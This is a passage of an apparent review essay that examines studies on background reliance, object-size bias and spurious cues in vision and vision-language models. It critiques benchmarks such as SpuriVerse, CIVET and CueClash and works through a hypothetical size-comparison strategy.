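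### Can attribution to context stay the same?

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that object size matters. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used 3,602 photographs from ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and includes versions with changed backgrounds. They measured the share of attribution that fell on the context (everything outside the object). This share was about the same for objects filling 30% to 50% of the image as for objects filling less than 20%. They concluded that an object's size does not markedly affect how a model uses context.

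However, their measure does not correct for object area. Suppose 60% of the attribution falls on the object in both groups. An object filling 40% of the image then receives 1.5 times the attribution it would if attribution were spread evenly over the image, while one filling 15% receives 4 times as much. Equal shares of attribution would therefore mean that the maps concentrate much more strongly on small objects.

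The measure is also insensitive to what the context contains. Over 30% of the attribution still fell on the background when it was entirely black. A network may need some of those pixels to find the object's outline, but the result suggests that much of the attribution to context comes from the attribution methods. This could easily hide a real difference in reliance on context.

Adhikari and colleagues compared different photographs with naturally large or small objects, while Fatima and colleagues resized the same objects. The networks in Fatima's study also had to choose among 1,000 classes rather than nine broad ones, a task where a small loss of detail matters more. The two studies' results are compatible, and swapping the background is the more direct test of whether a network depends on it.

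### Lower accuracy without more reliance on background

A fall in accuracy can still be misleading when other things change along with the background. As described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues found that CLIP did much worse on the hard half of CounterAnimals than on the easy half, but the background accounted for nearly the same share of errors in both. Multiplying each half's share by its error rate gives background errors on about 2.0% of the easy images and 3.4% of the hard ones, so the background accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in accuracy.

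The paper's own dataset, COVAR, shows the same problem with controlled changes. One version of CLIP scored 52.2% on objects with new backgrounds. Its accuracy fell to 26.1% when the viewpoint changed as well, and to 25.0% when the object's scale changed. The two falls are almost equal, but the background's share of the errors rose from 15.6% to only 16.8% with the change in viewpoint, compared with 33.9% with the change in scale.

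This supports the view that models rely more on the background when objects are small, but some errors may count as background-driven only because the attribution map is coarse. Agarwal and colleagues classify an error as background-driven by comparing this map with masks of the object and background. The map consists of patches, each 16 pixels wide in this version of CLIP, and patches extend past the edges of a small object more than those of a large one.

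### Spurious cues found in the wild

The studies described so far chose the cue in advance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues instead identified cues from a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and it answered 11,225 incorrectly. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might explain, and human reviewers kept 194. In one example, an umbrella could lead a model to say that the weather is rainy despite visible sunlight.

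To check each suspected cue, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cues for which at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower when the cue was present. Generating new images is a weaker intervention than redrawing one shape, because the image generator can change other details too. With ten images on each side, a cue can also easily meet the threshold by luck. A model that had a 50% chance of getting each image right, regardless of the cue, would show a drop this large 13% of the time, and testing three models makes it more likely that a cue with no effect is kept.

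The benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the 124 original questions and the 1,240 generated images with the cue. None of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 35% on the original questions, where guessing would score 40.7%. The models scored between 68% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores are partly due to selection, because GPT-4o had answered every original question incorrectly and other models often make similar mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test for models that were not used to choose the cues. The best score on them was 50.5%, by o4-mini.

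Training on the generated images raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 35% to 78% on original questions with cues it had not seen, but lowered it from 81% to 67% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may rely on shortcuts to answer some ordinary questions. Another explanation is that the model learned a new shortcut, avoiding the tempting answer, because that answer was always wrong in these training images. This would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right. Training on a mixture of both kinds of image gave 65% on the questions with unseen cues and 74% on ordinary questions.

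### Size bias in descriptions of scenes

The largest category in SpuriVerse, with 37% of the cues, covers errors in which the model focuses on the most visually dominant object. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) measured a similar tendency in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*. They used an image-editing model to remove objects one at a time from 307 photographs, producing 1,306 edited versions, and human annotators checked that each object was gone. They did not remove objects covering more than 30% of the image, because removing them could distort the rest of the scene.

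People and 19 vision-language models then described what was happening in each image in one sentence. Wen and colleagues turned the sentences into numerical vectors and defined an object's importance, which they call counterfactual semantic saliency, as:

importance = 1 − average similarity between descriptions with and without the object

Wen and colleagues found that descriptions from two groups of people gave the same most important object in 73% of scenes, while the models matched people in only 57% to 65%. Importance also rose more strongly with an object's area for the models than for people. In one scene, removing a fishing rod changed people's descriptions from fishing equipment to trash, but removing a larger white bird changed the models' descriptions more than removing the rod did.

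Models with more excess size bias agreed less with people (correlation −0.61 across the 19 models). Wen and colleagues call size bias the main driver of the disagreement. A correlation across 19 models, some of them closely related, is weak evidence of a cause, although the same analysis found no clear relationship for the other three biases. Some models also inferred a missing object from its surroundings or described it as if it were there. A low importance score can therefore mean that the model guessed the object rather than ignored it.

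Attribution maps would not have revealed the same pattern. For one small open model, Wen and colleagues ranked the objects by attention weights, Grad-CAM and a combination of the two. On average, all three rankings correlated negatively with the measured importance, with coefficients between −0.24 and −0.34.

### Why size bias can look like the size rule

The size rule gives the largest object more than twice the weight of the smallest, so a model that responds mostly to large objects can appear to follow it. Suppose a model labels the target "big" if its area exceeds a weighted average of the other objects' areas, with each object weighted in proportion to its area. This model never identifies the largest or smallest object, yet it gets most of the earlier examples right. The target's area is again 80.

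| Scene | Weighted average of other objects | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, **80**, 120 | 89.0 | small | small |
| Largest shrinks to 90 | 67.6 | big | big |
| The 50 grows to 70 | 91.8 | small | small |
| 30, 70, **80**, 90 | 73.2 | big | big |
| Smallest grows to 70 | 77.8 | big | small |

Editing the smallest object reveals the model's error. A test that changed only the largest object and an irrelevant one would miss it, as would a test that checked only whether the largest object receives the most attribution. In the first scene, deleting the object of area 120 changes the gap between the target and the average by 46.5, deleting the irrelevant object of area 50 changes it by 13.0, and deleting the smallest object changes it by 10.4. The irrelevant object matters slightly more than the smallest, which contradicts the rule but is easy to overlook beside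 the much larger effect of the object of area 120.

Wen and colleagues' results make this a plausible strategy to test for, but they do not show that any current model uses it, because the researchers asked for descriptions of scenes rather than comparisons of size.

### Comparing the sizes of two objects

Simple drawings can test size comparison in vision-language models without the complications of photographs. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) placed a yellow star and a yellow triangle in a grid of 81 cells. Each shape was either regular-sized or small, with the small version half as wide and half as high. The models had to say whether one shape was smaller than, larger than or the same size as the other.

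Qwen2-VL 7B scored 54% and CLIP 49%, while Molmo and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT scored 30% to 33%. Rizzoli and colleagues give chance as 33%, but this baseline is too low. Their 25,920 scenes correspond to four combinations of star and triangle in 6,480 arrangements each, and the shapes are the same size in two of the combinations. A model that always answered "same" would therefore score 50%. CLIP apparently gave that answer almost every time, and Qwen2-VL scored only four points above 50%.

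In separate tests with a single shape on a plain background, accuracy was usually lower on the small version too. So small objects can be hard to recognise even without misleading scenery, and this may also be true in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet.

These results are weak evidence of what such models could learn. LXMERT, from 2019, reached 93.4% on MALeViC's POS1 task after training for it. Scores also depend on the form of the question. Qwen2-VL 7B scored 46% in CIVET when choosing among eight relative positions, but close to 100% on simple scenes in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested only left, right, above and below.

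Newer models compare the sizes of flat shapes much better. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) included control images with a real 10% size difference. Claude Sonnet chose the larger side in at least 99% of cases, as did Claude Haiku when it could reason before answering. Without reasoning, Haiku chose it in 77%. In CIVET, one shape was twice as wide as the other, a far greater difference, so the low scores from 2025 do not describe current models. But neither test involves a threshold that depends on the largest and smallest objects in a scene, and choosing the larger of two shapes is only part of applying one.

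### Size in the picture and size in the scene

Scenes with depth remain difficult because an object's size in the picture depends on its distance from the camera. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) found that some models use apparent size to judge distance, so they make more mistakes when the farther object appears larger.

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests whether models judge relations between objects from the flat picture or from the three-dimensional layout. The rendered scenes contain four to eight simple solids, and the relations include which object is taller and whether one could pass between two others. For each relation, a cue in the flat picture, such as height in pixels, gives the right answer for exactly half the statements, so a model that uses only the cue would score 50%.

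In one scene, a cube has to pass through a gap. The cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it fits, but the cube is much nearer the camera, which makes it 132 pixels wide in the image while the gap is only 60. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all said that the cube would not fit. When Dan gave them a map of the same scene from above, all three said that it would.

With low reasoning effort, the three models scored 76% to 86% overall. Their accuracy was 18 to 37 points higher when the cue was right than when it was wrong. Some of the misleading statements were also harder for other reasons, such as one object hiding another. Without the two relations most affected, the gap was 7 to 29 points. More reasoning narrowed but did not close the gap on the passing task for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

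When the models received the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation, they answered 99% to 100% of the statements correctly. They could therefore make the comparisons, and their failures on images came mostly from not recovering the layout. A three-dimensional version of the size task would need the same kind of balance, so that the largest object in the scene is often not the largest in the picture. Otherwise, a model could pass by comparing pixel areas, which is the correct method in MALeViC but a shortcut in a scene with depth.
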